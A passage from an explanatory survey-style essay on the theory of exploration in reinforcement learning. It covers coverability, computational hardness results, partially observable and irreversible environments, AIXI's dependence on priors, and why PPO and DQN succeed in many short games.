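A robot that moves on a grid of 100 squares and sees each square through a noisy camera will almost never see the same image twice. The Bellman rank is still at most 100, provided the robot's value estimates depend only on the current image. Foster and Rakhlin stress that the candidate value functions can be nonlinear, such as neural networks. But the algorithm has to go through all N of them, so it saves data but not running time.

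*Bilinear Classes* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) brought most of these conditions into one framework and added new cases. For example, polynomially many episodes are enough if both Q* and the best policy's value function V* are weighted sums of known features, but not if only Q* is. Weisz, Szepesvári and György showed that the number of episodes needed becomes exponential again if these sums match Q* and V* only in states the agent can reach. The framework does not cover every tractable case, since it excludes the deterministic environments of Wen and Van Roy.

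### Coverability of the lock and the tree

The easiest of these conditions to work out by hand is *coverability*, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It asks whether a single dataset could represent every policy. More exactly, an environment has coverability C if at each step there is some distribution over state-action pairs such that no policy visits any pair more than C times as often as that distribution does. Xie and colleagues prove an equivalent formula:

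C = max over steps h of Σ_(s, a) max_π P(policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h)

At any step after the first in the three-button lock, the agent is either jammed or at the one position it could have reached without mistakes. Two states with three actions each make six state-action pairs. For each pair, some policy reaches it with certainty, so C = 6 however long the lock is. In the tree with three actions and 50 steps, there are 3^50 final branches, and for each one some policy reaches it with certainty, so C = 3^50.

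Xie and colleagues prove that low coverability and Bellman completeness together make exploration efficient, even though the agent never sees the ideal dataset. An optimistic agent is wrong only where it has little experience, and if the policies overlap heavily, its past episodes soon cover most of the places it could go. The average loss falls below ε within on the order of H² · C · log(N)/ε² episodes, ignoring further logarithmic factors. For the lock with ε = 0.1, that is 1.5 million times log N, far more than the 101 attempts in the previous section but far fewer than the tree requires.

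It matters that the dataset covers *all* policies, because one that covers only the best policy exists even for the tree. It could consist of the rewarded path. Anyone who has this dataset can solve the task at once, but its existence doesn't help an agent that has to search for that path.

Coverability also holds in some settings where other conditions fail. C does not rise if the agent sees the lock through a noisy camera, or if a television whose pictures it can't influence plays in the background. By contrast, *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) constructs a task with two actions and two steps where d irrelevant factors make the Bellman rank at least d − 1. But Xie and colleagues' guarantee still needs completeness, and they say it is unclear how to build a complete function class for every such task. They call their result for background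 noise a "luckiness" guarantee, meaning that it holds if the chosen class happens to be complete.

### Do real tasks meet the conditions?

Jiang and colleagues described the exponential lower bounds as "fairly pathological" and wrote that most real problems have much more structure. Three years later, Du and colleagues said nearly the opposite about their own bound. Neither group measured a real task. Most of the evidence for structure comes from models designed to have it, such as a small grid seen through a camera.

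Xie and colleagues mention Atari games, where the pixels come from a much smaller internal state. Even that state can take a huge number of values. The Atari 2600 had 128 bytes of working memory, which allows 2^1024 values, or about 10^308. Only a tiny share of these ever occur in a game, and coverability might be far lower still, but the size of the memory does not prove that it is. Measuring coverability directly would require knowing how often the best possible policy for reaching each state would reach it, and that is much of what exploration is supposed to find out. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) turns a related quantity into an objective for an exploring agent, but leaves a comparison with the leading exploration methods for deep reinforcement learning to future work.

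Text branches like the tree, and for each possible answer, some policy writes it with certainty. If the agent considers all policies, the coverability of 20-token answers is therefore the number of such answers, which is 10^94 (see the previous section). Coverability can be much lower if the agent considers only policies close to one that already writes sensible text, such as a pretrained model.

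## Is the obstacle too little data or too much computation?

An agent can have all the data it needs and still be unable to work out what to do next. The elimination algorithm of Jiang and colleagues, from the previous section, saves data but has to check every candidate Q-function. If the Q-function is a neural network with 1,000 one-bit weights, there are 2^1000 candidates, or about 10^301. The number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of that number, about 693, so collecting the data is manageable, but checking every candidate is infeasible.

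A cleverer algorithm might avoid checking the candidates one by one, but for some problems researchers have proved that every algorithm is slow unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

### Searching for the solution to a formula

Several of these proofs use 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause names three variables with a required value (true or false) for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three has its required value. The task is to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but finding one is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

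*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an environment built around such a formula. Its rules are simple enough for a constant-depth circuit to compute, but computing the best policy is NP-hard. An agent could therefore know all the rules, and need no more data, but still not know how to act.

Kane, Lovett and colleagues found the same difficulty in a setting where a polynomial number of episodes is provably enough (*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They assume that both Q* and V* are weighted sums of known features, one of the conditions listed in the previous section. Their environments have deterministic transitions and only two or three actions. They proved that no randomised algorithm finds a good policy in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could solve every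 problem in NP in polynomial time.

Their construction starts with a formula that has v variables and exactly one solution. Each state holds an assignment of true or false to every variable. The agent sees the first clause that this assignment violates, and its three actions each flip one of the variables in that clause. The solution satisfies the clause, so at least one of the three variables must have the wrong value. At least one flip therefore always moves the agent closer to the solution, but the agent doesn't know which. A random flip can lead away from the solution two times out of three. Whitehead calculated that with odds like these, the expected time to reach a goal doubles with each extra step of distance.

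The agent gets no reward until it reaches the solution or runs out of time. It then receives 1 with probability

(1 − (steps taken + variables still wrong) / (H + v))^r

and 0 otherwise, where H = v^r. With 20 variables and r = 3, the horizon is 8,000 steps. An agent that reaches the solution within 20 steps is rewarded more than 99% of the time. One that runs out of time with ten variables still wrong is rewarded about twice in a billion attempts. The expression is a polynomial in the unknown solution, so 16,000 features are enough to represent the optimal values exactly.

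A program that has only the formula can simulate this environment, except for the reward for running out of time. It can't compute that reward, but it can set it to zero, and the change will almost never affect an agent that makes only a polynomial number of attempts. Any agent that quickly learned a good policy would therefore also solve the formula quickly. The formula already determines the answer, so finding it would not require more data.

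The problem's hardness depends on the rewards being random. If the agent received the exact probability in place of a 0 or 1, it could calculate how many variables were wrong at the end of any path. It could then find the solution by comparing paths whose endings differ in one variable. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, report that with deterministic rewards the problem can be solved in time proportional to d × H, where d is the number of features. For random rewards, they prove a stronger lower bound than in 2022, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms. Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, the time needed is at least exponential in the fourth root of the smaller of d and H. That root is only ten when both are 10,000, so the bound is weak for problems of moderate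 size. Their best algorithms take time exponential in the smaller of d and √H.

### Few hidden states behind many images

The formula environments have an enormous number of states. Computation might be easier when there are few underlying states and only the observations are complicated, as with the robot in the previous section that moves on 100 squares and sees them through a noisy camera. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) studies this case.

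They use a model called a *block MDP*, which has a small number of hidden states, here the squares. Each hidden state produces random observations, the images, and no two hidden states ever produce the same image. A function called the decoder therefore maps every image to its square. If the agent knew the decoder, it could use the algorithms for small environments, but it knows only a set of candidate decoders, Φ, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions, the horizon and log |Φ|. But the general algorithms with this guarantee take time polynomial in |Φ| itself, which is exponential in the size of the network.

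The matching supervised problem is *regression*. The learner gets images labeled 0 or 1, where the probability of a 1 depends only on the square, and has to predict that probability for new images. A label might record whether the robot's wheels slipped on that square.

Learning to act in a block MDP is at least as hard as regression, which theorists believe is intractable for neural networks in the worst case. Golowich and colleagues consider this a poor explanation of why reinforcement learning is hard, because people routinely train networks to make predictions successfully. They ask instead whether exploration is harder than prediction. They study *reward-free* exploration, in which the agent must find a set of policies that reaches every hidden state nearly as often as any policy could. The agent can then use these policies to collect data to learn any reward.

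### Parities with noisy labels

Their answer depends on a problem from cryptography. Take a secret string of three bits, s₁s₂s₃. The learner sees random strings, each with a label that is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in the positions where the secret has a 1, and 0 otherwise. If the secret is 101, only the first and third positions count, so the labels look like this:

| String | Label | What it says about the secret |
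|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ is odd |
| 011 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ is odd |
| 111 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even |

Comparing the first and last rows gives s₃ = 1. The middle row then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The same elimination works quickly for thousands of bits.

Now suppose each label is wrong 40% of the time. The value of s₃ came from two labels, so it is right if both are correct or both are wrong, which has probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The value of s₂ came from all three labels and is right only 50.4% of the time. For long secrets, elimination combines so many labels that its results are barely more accurate than guessing.

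With 100 bits and this much noise, on the order of 10,000 examples are still enough to identify the secret, because the true secret agrees with about 60% of the labels and every other candidate with about half. But finding it by comparing every candidate with the labels means testing 2^100 candidates, or about 10^30. Faster methods exist, but the best ones known in 2024 still took a very long time when the labels were almost pure noise.

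If a label is right with probability 1/2 + δ, the number of examples needed grows with 1/δ². Golowich and colleagues assume that for very small δ, the computation time needed grows faster than any fixed power of 1/δ. Reducing δ to δ² would then make the problem much harder computationally, although the number of examples needed would rise only polynomially.

### Why exploring costs more than predicting

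A two-step environment shows how they use this assumption. The hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and so is unrelated to anything the agent has done. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the next hidden state is the sum of the two, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Each observation contains a random string and a bit. The bit is the string's noisy parity label with the hidden state added to it. (The observation also contains an encrypted copy of the hidden state, so that somebody with the secret could decode it.)

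In regression, the learner has labels correlated with the hidden state. Adding such a label to the bit partly cancels the hidden state and leaves a noisy parity problem. If the parity labels have δ = 0.001 and the regression labels match the hidden state 60% of the time, the combined bit is right with probability 50.02%.

An exploring agent has no such labels, and it learns nothing from a single observation because the hidden state acts as a random mask. It can cancel the hidden state by adding the two observations from one episode and its own action. But this also combines the parity noise from both observations, and the result is right with probability only 50.0002%. Golowich and colleagues prove that no other way of using the episode avoids this difficulty. They show that a program can simulate an entire episode from a single example of the noisier parity problem, so a fast exploring agent,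 together with a solver for the easier parity problem, would solve the noisier one.

Two steps are too few for the full result, because random play often reaches both hidden states. The full proof uses a longer environment, called a counter. At each step, the environment draws a random bit that the agent has to match, and the hidden state includes the number of matches so far. Random play matches all H bits with probability 1/2^H, so the agent must learn to read the bit from its observations.

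The combination lock would not have worked as an example here, even seen through a noisy camera. An agent can try different first buttons and label each later image with the button it pressed. The correct button leads to different images from the wrong ones, so regression on these labels teaches the agent to tell "jammed" from "not jammed". In the counter, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of hidden states, so labelling images by action cannot help the agent tell those states apart.

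The theorem shows that, under the parity assumption, for any constant C there is a family of block MDPs where reward-free exploration takes at least (H · A · S · log |Φ|)^C times as long as regression, where S is the number of hidden states. (Formally, it rules out algorithms that stay within such a factor on both time and samples, with some technical limits on the programs.) If exploration were faster than this, an algorithm for parities with signal δ could be turned into one for signal close to δ² with little extra computation. Repeating the step would extend the algorithm to signals of roughly δ⁴, δ⁸ and so on, until it was faster than the assumption allows.

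The gap is a factor polynomial in the size of the environment, which is small compared with the time regression already takes in these environments. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that exploration might take at most the square of the time for regression. By their account, learning to earn a particular reward also takes time and samples only exponential in the horizon H, and H is so short that this is far less than regression takes. The theorem therefore does not show that ordinary, reward-directed learning is harder than regression.

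The result for reward-directed learning is different. Suppose the agent can call a solver that performs regression instantly. In some block MDPs, it still needs time exponential in some power of H · A · S · log |Φ|, unless the solver is exponentially accurate. The proof assumes that strong ciphers exist and uses one to scramble the observations in an environment much like the counter. Any labels the agent computes from its experience are almost unrelated to the hidden state, so the solver returns a nearly constant prediction. This rules out a general method for turning a good predictor into a good agent. It doesn't establish that acting is harder than predicting, because regression without the solver is also hard in these environments.

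### Where prediction is enough

Golowich and colleagues also list cases in which a regression solver is enough. In one, the agent already has data covering every hidden state that any policy can reach. In another, each episode has only one decision, so choosing actions at random explores well enough.

The most informative case is a block MDP with deterministic transitions, where the images may still be noisy. For each hidden state it can reach at a given step, the agent keeps one sequence of actions that leads there. It extends each sequence by every possible action and compares the new sequences in pairs. For each pair, it collects images from both sequences, labels each image by its sequence, and trains a predictor to guess the label. Guessing 1/2 every time gives a mean squared error of 1/4. If the predictor can't get below 1/8, the two sequences lead to the same hidden state, and the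 agent drops one of them.

On the three-button lock with 50 positions and a noisy camera, the agent keeps at most two sequences, one that jams the lock and one that doesn't. Extending each by one button gives at most six sequences, or 15 pairs, per step, so the 50 steps take at most 750 regressions.

Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, studied reward-free exploration in block MDPs with random transitions. Under a mild condition on the decoders, they prove that it is necessary and sufficient for the agent to solve regression on pairs of observations, for example to predict which action led from one image to the other. If the agent can reset to earlier observations, ordinary regression is enough.

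Text generation has both of these advantages. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and a program can return to any earlier text and continue differently. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) describes the transitions as deterministic and known. Text generation has no hidden state to decode, so this form of the gap between exploration and prediction does not carry over to it.

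Exploring text can still be infeasible, because the reductions above take time polynomial in the number of hidden states, and each distinct text is a separate state. The formula environments of 2022 are also deterministic. A language model could receive a 3-SAT formula in its prompt and a reward from a checker for writing down the solution. It would have all the information it needs, but finding the solution could still take more than polynomial time. Foster and colleagues prove a related bound for language models, where the computation required, but not the data, depends on how much probability the base model already puts on good answers.

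### Are encrypted environments a fair test?

Warehouses don't encrypt their robots' positions, so it is reasonable to doubt that theorems about ciphers apply to them. Hardness proofs use ciphers partly because they have few other starting points. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) lists three main ways to prove that no efficient method can learn a class of functions: pseudorandomness, public-key cryptography, and assumptions that certain problems are hard on average. Cryptographic assumptions also have an advantage over NP-hardness, because they make learning hard for typical members of a class and not just for the worst one (*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, 2025).

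Golowich and colleagues agree that worst-case theory is a bad guide to supervised learning, since it predicts failure where methods succeed in practice. Nobody can say exactly which properties of natural data make prediction easy, so they take the computation that prediction requires as given and ask how much more exploration needs. They consider a lower bound on this added computation more meaningful than one that only restates the worst-case hardness of prediction.

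The comparison only partly answers the objection. It correctly separates the two tasks, but the environments in the proof still use encryption, and prediction in them is very slow. Golowich and colleagues say the strongest result to hope for would be an environment where regression takes polynomial time but exploration is cryptographically hard, and they do not have one. The proof is more useful for identifying what makes exploration hard, which is that no fixed sequence of actions changes the distribution of hidden states. Many physical tasks lack this property. A robot that turns left sees different things from one that turns right, and it can use its own actions as labels. Tasks are more likely to have the property when the right action depends entirely on a random cue that the agent can't yet read.

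### Slow learning with exact gradients

An algorithm can also be slow on a problem that is easy for other algorithms. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a basic form of policy gradient, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE. In a softmax policy, the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its parameter θ(s, a). Rewards are discounted, so a reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its value, and about the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

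Li and colleagues give the algorithm every advantage. Training starts from all states equally often, the initial policy chooses uniformly among at most three actions, and each update uses the exact slope of the expected return rather than an estimate from episodes. Even so, for some environments with S states, the number of updates needed to get within 0.07 of the best average value is at least on the order of

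S^(2^(c/(1 − γ))),

divided by the step size, where c is a constant. This is doubly exponential in the number of steps that matter.

Their environment is essentially a chain. In every state, the best action is to move down the chain, which eventually earns a reward close to 1, but stopping immediately earns about 0.5. At first, moving down is worth less than stopping, because the policy further down is still poor. The updates therefore make moving down less likely. When the lower states have finally learned to act well, moving down becomes the better choice, but by then its probability is tiny. The slope for each parameter is

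d(s) · π(a | s) · [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / (1 − γ),

where d(s) is the discounted share of time spent in state s. If π(a | s) has dropped to one in a million, the slope is a million times smaller than the value of the action would otherwise justify.

Training therefore can't get a state right until it has got the states below it right, and it must then undo what it learned about that state in the meantime. Li and colleagues show that the number of updates a state needs is at least about the 1.5th power of the number needed by the state two places below. Ignoring constants, if one state needs 1,000 updates, the state two places above it needs about 32,000, the state two places above that needs 5.6 million, and the next needs 13 billion.

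The difficulty comes from the way this algorithm changes its policy. More data could not help, since the algorithm already has the exact slope, and the problem isn't computationally hard, since dynamic programming would solve the same chain easily. Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update to remove the factor π(a | s), needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) updates to get within ε of the best value, regardless of the number of states. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.07, that is about 140,000 updates. Li and colleagues note that this variant underlies popular algorithms such as PPO and TRPO. But those algorithms have to estimate the slope from episodes, so they still need to try a rare action to detect that it has become a good one.

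## What do the theorems say about an agent meant for every environment?

The efficient algorithms described so far assume that the agent can see its state, or at least an image that identifies the state. They also assume that the agent can start over after every mistake and knows in advance what family of environments it is in. An agent meant for every environment can't rely on any of these assumptions.

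### When the agent can't see its state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent gets only observations of a hidden state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the examples of a medical system that sees lab results but not the disease, and a dialogue agent that reads what users write but can't observe what they want. Different states can produce the same observation, so the agent may need its whole history of actions and observations to decide what to do.

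Suppose the three-button lock with 50 positions has a blank panel, so the agent can't tell whether the lock is on track or jammed until the last press, when it opens or stays shut. When the agent could see the jam, it needed at most 101 attempts. Now a failed attempt rules out only one code, as in the tree, so every algorithm again needs on the order of A^H episodes in its worst case. The lock still has only two possible states at each step, so no guarantee that is polynomial in the number of states can hold for all POMDPs.

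Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved such a bound for environments with deterministic transitions and 2H states. The bound holds even if the agent starts with a list of A^H candidate Q-functions that includes the right one. In the fully observed problems that Jiang and colleagues studied, the data needed grew only with the logarithm of the list's length, which is about 55 for this lock.

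Even a poor signal can change this. Suppose a light on the lock turns green 60% of the time when the lock is on track and 40% of the time when it is jammed. The agent can enter the presses it already knows, try a button for the next press, and count how often the light turns green. With 400 repetitions per button, it finds the code within 40,000 episodes more than 99% of the time.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, use a condition that measures how informative such signals are. A belief b gives a probability for each hidden state, and O·b is the distribution of observations that this belief predicts. A POMDP is γ-observable if every two beliefs b and b′ satisfy

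‖O·b − O·b′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Being certain that the lock is on track and being certain that it is jammed are beliefs that differ by 2. The colours they predict, 60/40 and 40/60, differ by 0.4, so the light has γ = 0.2. The blank panel has γ = 0.

If γ is not too small, the agent's belief soon stops depending on what it believed long ago, and the agent can treat a short recent history as its state. Golowich and colleagues turn this into a learning algorithm whose time and data are quasipolynomial, which means that they grow roughly like n^(log n), faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. No algorithm can do much better if 3-SAT takes exponential time. (AI systems have produced candidate refutations of that hypothesis, according to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report,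 so this limit may not last.)

In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) use a closely related condition to reduce the number of episodes needed to a polynomial. Their agent considers all the models of the environment that explain its data nearly as well as the best one does, and acts on the one under which it could earn the most reward. The guarantee limits the data the agent needs but not the computation, because finding the best policy for a given model is computationally intractable in general.

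Liu and colleagues also consider signals that become informative only over m steps. Their bound then includes a factor polynomial in A^m, and they prove that some problems require at least about A^(m−1) episodes. For example, if the lock showed its true state after every fifth press, the agent could search the code in ten blocks of 3^5 = 243 combinations each and would need at most about 2,400 attempts. The exponential growth comes from the longest stretch without information, which can be short even in a long task.

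A condition can make planning easier without helping the agent learn. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) proves that an agent that already knows the environment's rules can find a near-optimal policy in quasipolynomial time if, for every hidden state, a guess based on the current observation is right with probability at least ρ. The lock with the blank panel meets this condition with ρ = 1/2, since a coin flip between the two states it could be in is right half the time. Planning is easy for an agent that knows the code, but an agent that doesn't know it still has 3^50 possible codes to search.

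### Mistakes that cannot be undone

If one wrong press broke the lock for good, an agent that knew nothing about the code would open it with probability 3^−50, whatever algorithm it used. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an even simpler case, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

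Most guarantees therefore assume either that the agent restarts regularly or that it can get from any state to any other. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the second assumption as a main limitation of standard optimistic algorithms. Researchers can also require only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent in a trap meets this weaker standard if it does as well as the trap allows.

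Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even the lower standard is dangerous. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. Their agent gets no resets, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also make a "No Heaven" assumption that, in the true environment, the best achievable value never approaches the value of receiving a reward of 1 at every later step. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to bring its destruction about. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this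 ability "incapacitated", because a real-world agent that could no longer do anything fatal would have lost many ordinary abilities.

The proof runs as follows, with jumping off a cliff as the example:

1. Suppose the agent has endless opportunities to jump but does so only five times.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth jump and then pays a reward of 1 forever. A program could simulate the change, and the agent's experience so far fits both environments equally well.
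3. In the second environment, the agent would keep passing up a perfect future for a worse one. It would not be asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the definition.
4. The same argument works for any number of jumps and any computable plan, so the agent must try every plan infinitely often. If jumping destroys it with probability at least ε each time, it survives n jumps with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 1%, that is 0.004% after 1,000 jumps.

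A second version covers agents that become optimal only on average over time. For these agents, the event either happens or stops being accessible with any regular frequency.

The theorem sets no bound on when disaster must strike, so it doesn't establish that any particular agent is in danger soon. It also depends on treating every computable environment as a real possibility, including one where the first five jumps off a cliff go badly and the sixth goes well. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. A sensible agent has to make the same choice, giving up asymptotic optimality and deciding without direct evidence that some things are not worth trying.

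Training in a simulator postpones the problem, because mistakes there, such as losing a game of chess, do no real damage. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet unfamiliar situations once people start using it. Their agent asks a mentor what to do in such situations and reuses the answers in similar ones. They prove that its average loss per step relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero. But the guarantee is weak when states have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, the bound on the average loss shrinks like T^(−1/22), where T is the number of steps, so halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps. Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Neither method trains the agent on reward alone if the mentor is a person.

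### An agent that considers every possibility

An agent that has to judge in advance what is worth trying could start by considering every possibility. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, does this by considering every computable environment, including its rewards. It gives environment ν a starting weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture. No computer can run AIXI exactly, since K is uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments with these weights. Another agent may still do better in an individual environment.

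AIXI explores only when it expects to gain enough reward to make up for what it gives up, so it can stop too early. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action giving 0 forever, and it discounts rewards by 10% per step. If it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, that probability rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent takes the safe action forever, even if the risky one would have started giving 1 at step 101.

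How much an agent explores therefore depends on its *prior*, the weights it starts with. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language (formally, the universal Turing machine). For pure prediction this choice matters little, because a different language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no similar bound holds for AIXI.

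The construction starts from an ordinary prior and any computable policy π, such as always pulling a lever that gives a reward of 0.1. It adds an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π, but gives 0 reward forever once the agent departs from π. The new prior, called "dogmatic", mixes this environment with the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to ε. As long as the agent follows π, both parts predict the same observations, so no evidence changes the ratio. For ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that any other action would reduce its reward to 0 forever. Since rewards are at most 1, it values another action at no more than about 0.0099, so it keeps pulling the lever for 0.1.

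The dogmatic prior still gives some weight to every computable environment. Requiring that the two programming languages translate easily into each other isn't enough to exclude it. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. Translation the other way takes more bits, but not many more if π is simple. In a task of predicting bits, such a prior could make AIXI get only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing. Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence be measured as average reward across all computable environments. By that measure, every computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum under some prior.

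Leike and Hutter point out that making AIXI explore more reduces its dependence on the prior. But an agent that explores enough to overcome any prior has to try actions it considers very likely to be disastrous, so it runs into the problem Cohen and colleagues describe.

### One structured world

An agent meant for every environment therefore needs assumptions about which environments are likely. Experience won't always correct wrong assumptions, because the assumptions determine what the agent tries and so what it experiences. This doesn't rule out a general agent with good assumptions, but it leaves open the practical question of where those assumptions would come from.

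A natural reply is that an agent doesn't need to handle all environments, since it will only ever operate in one world, which is far from arbitrary. This reply works well against the "no free lunch" theorems, which are similar results for supervised learning. In one version, every learner gets 50% of unseen yes-or-no labels right on average. That average assumes all possible labellings are equally likely, so the examples a learner has seen contain no information about the rest. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption absurd for real situations.

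Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) provide evidence for the reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them into images, and trained computer vision networks on them. The networks generalised well, although the images had no meaningful spatial structure. Untrained language models also assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real data from very different fields share simple structure, and that one kind of learner can exploit it.

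Their experiments are about prediction, but simplicity helps much less with exploration. A random code for the blank lock takes only about 79 bits, less than ten characters of ordinary text, so by the standards of any real dataset, a world with this lock is hardly more complex than one without it. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses would try all-red and alternating codes first, but fewer than one code in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than 79, so for nearly all codes this preference barely helps the search.

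The real world contains such locks, because people choose passwords to be hard to guess. But people can't guess a good password either, so failing to guess one would not make an agent less general than a person. The agent needs a world where the tasks people care about give informative signals along the way and where fatal mistakes resemble things it already knows to avoid. That is a stronger assumption than simplicity, and it may hold for only some tasks.

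Even if the world has the right structure, the agent must start with assumptions that fit it or learn them safely. In reward-only training, these assumptions can come from sources such as the designer's choice of network or experience from earlier tasks with their own rewards. Animals get some of theirs from evolution. Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor or agent on it. If that data is human writing, the training is no longer reward-only.

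## Why does trial and error work in many games anyway?

Most agents in use don't explore in the careful ways that theorists recommend. PPO, a policy gradient algorithm, samples actions from its current policy, which starts out close to random. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the Q-function and explores with ε-greedy. Random exploration can take exponentially long, as it does on the lock, yet both algorithms learn to play many video games. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), the directed methods for small environments don't carry over directly to large ones, so deep reinforcement learning relies on heuristics. That explains why people use random exploration, but it doesn't explain why random exploration so often works.

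### Every state of 155 short games

To test an explanation, researchers need to know how hard an environment is, but for many video games nobody even knows the number of states. Laidlaw and colleagues, who proved the exponential bound for the tree, wrote a program that tries every action in every reachable state and records what happens. They ran it on 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of Procgen (a set of computer-generated games) and 33 on MiniGrid (simple mazes with doors and keys). To keep the number of states manageable, they limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps and most of the Atari versions to two actions per second. The largest environments still have tens of millions of states.

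They then trained PPO and DQN for five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of them and DQN in 117.

The complete records also let researchers calculate the Q-function of a policy that always acts at random, which is the average reward for taking an action and then playing randomly to the end. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent that always takes the action with the highest such value plays optimally, even though a random player wastes most opportunities.

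| Is it optimal to act greedily on the random policy's Q-function? | PPO succeeds | PPO fails |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the environments in which the actions with the highest value under random play are optimal, and 29% of the others. The policy gradient update may explain the difference. Early in training the policy is nearly random, so the average reward that follows an action is close to its value under random play. The first updates therefore favour the actions with the highest random-play values, which are the optimal ones in the first group of environments.

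The property is slightly less surprising than it looks from the figure of 104. When the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, random play has some chance of success after any action that leaves the goal within reach and none after any other action, so the greedy policy is always optimal. All 33 mazes are of this kind. The property holds in 71 (58%) of the other 122 environments.

Choosing the action with the highest random-play value is also optimal for the lock, which random pressing practically never opens. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves the same for language models that solve maths problems and are rewarded only for a correct final answer. But if only one 20-token answer is correct and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the right first token has a random-play value of about 10^−89, and no agent could collect enough episodes to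 identify that token.

Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, give an example where the property fails. A runner chooses between a ridge and a forest. The ridge path forks: one branch leads to the finish, worth 1, and the other into a chasm, worth 0. Both branches of the forest path lead to a slower finish, worth 3/4. Under random play the ridge is worth 1/2 on average, so the greedy policy takes the forest, although a runner who knows which branch to take should choose the ridge. Considering both decisions together would avoid this mistake.

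### How far ahead must the agent search?

Laidlaw and colleagues turned these observations into an algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It has two settings, a search depth k and a number of repetitions m, and builds up a sequence of actions as follows:

1. The agent lists all A^k possible sequences for the next k actions.
2. For each one, it plays m episodes. In each episode it repeats the actions it has already settled on, then plays the k listed actions, then acts randomly to the end.
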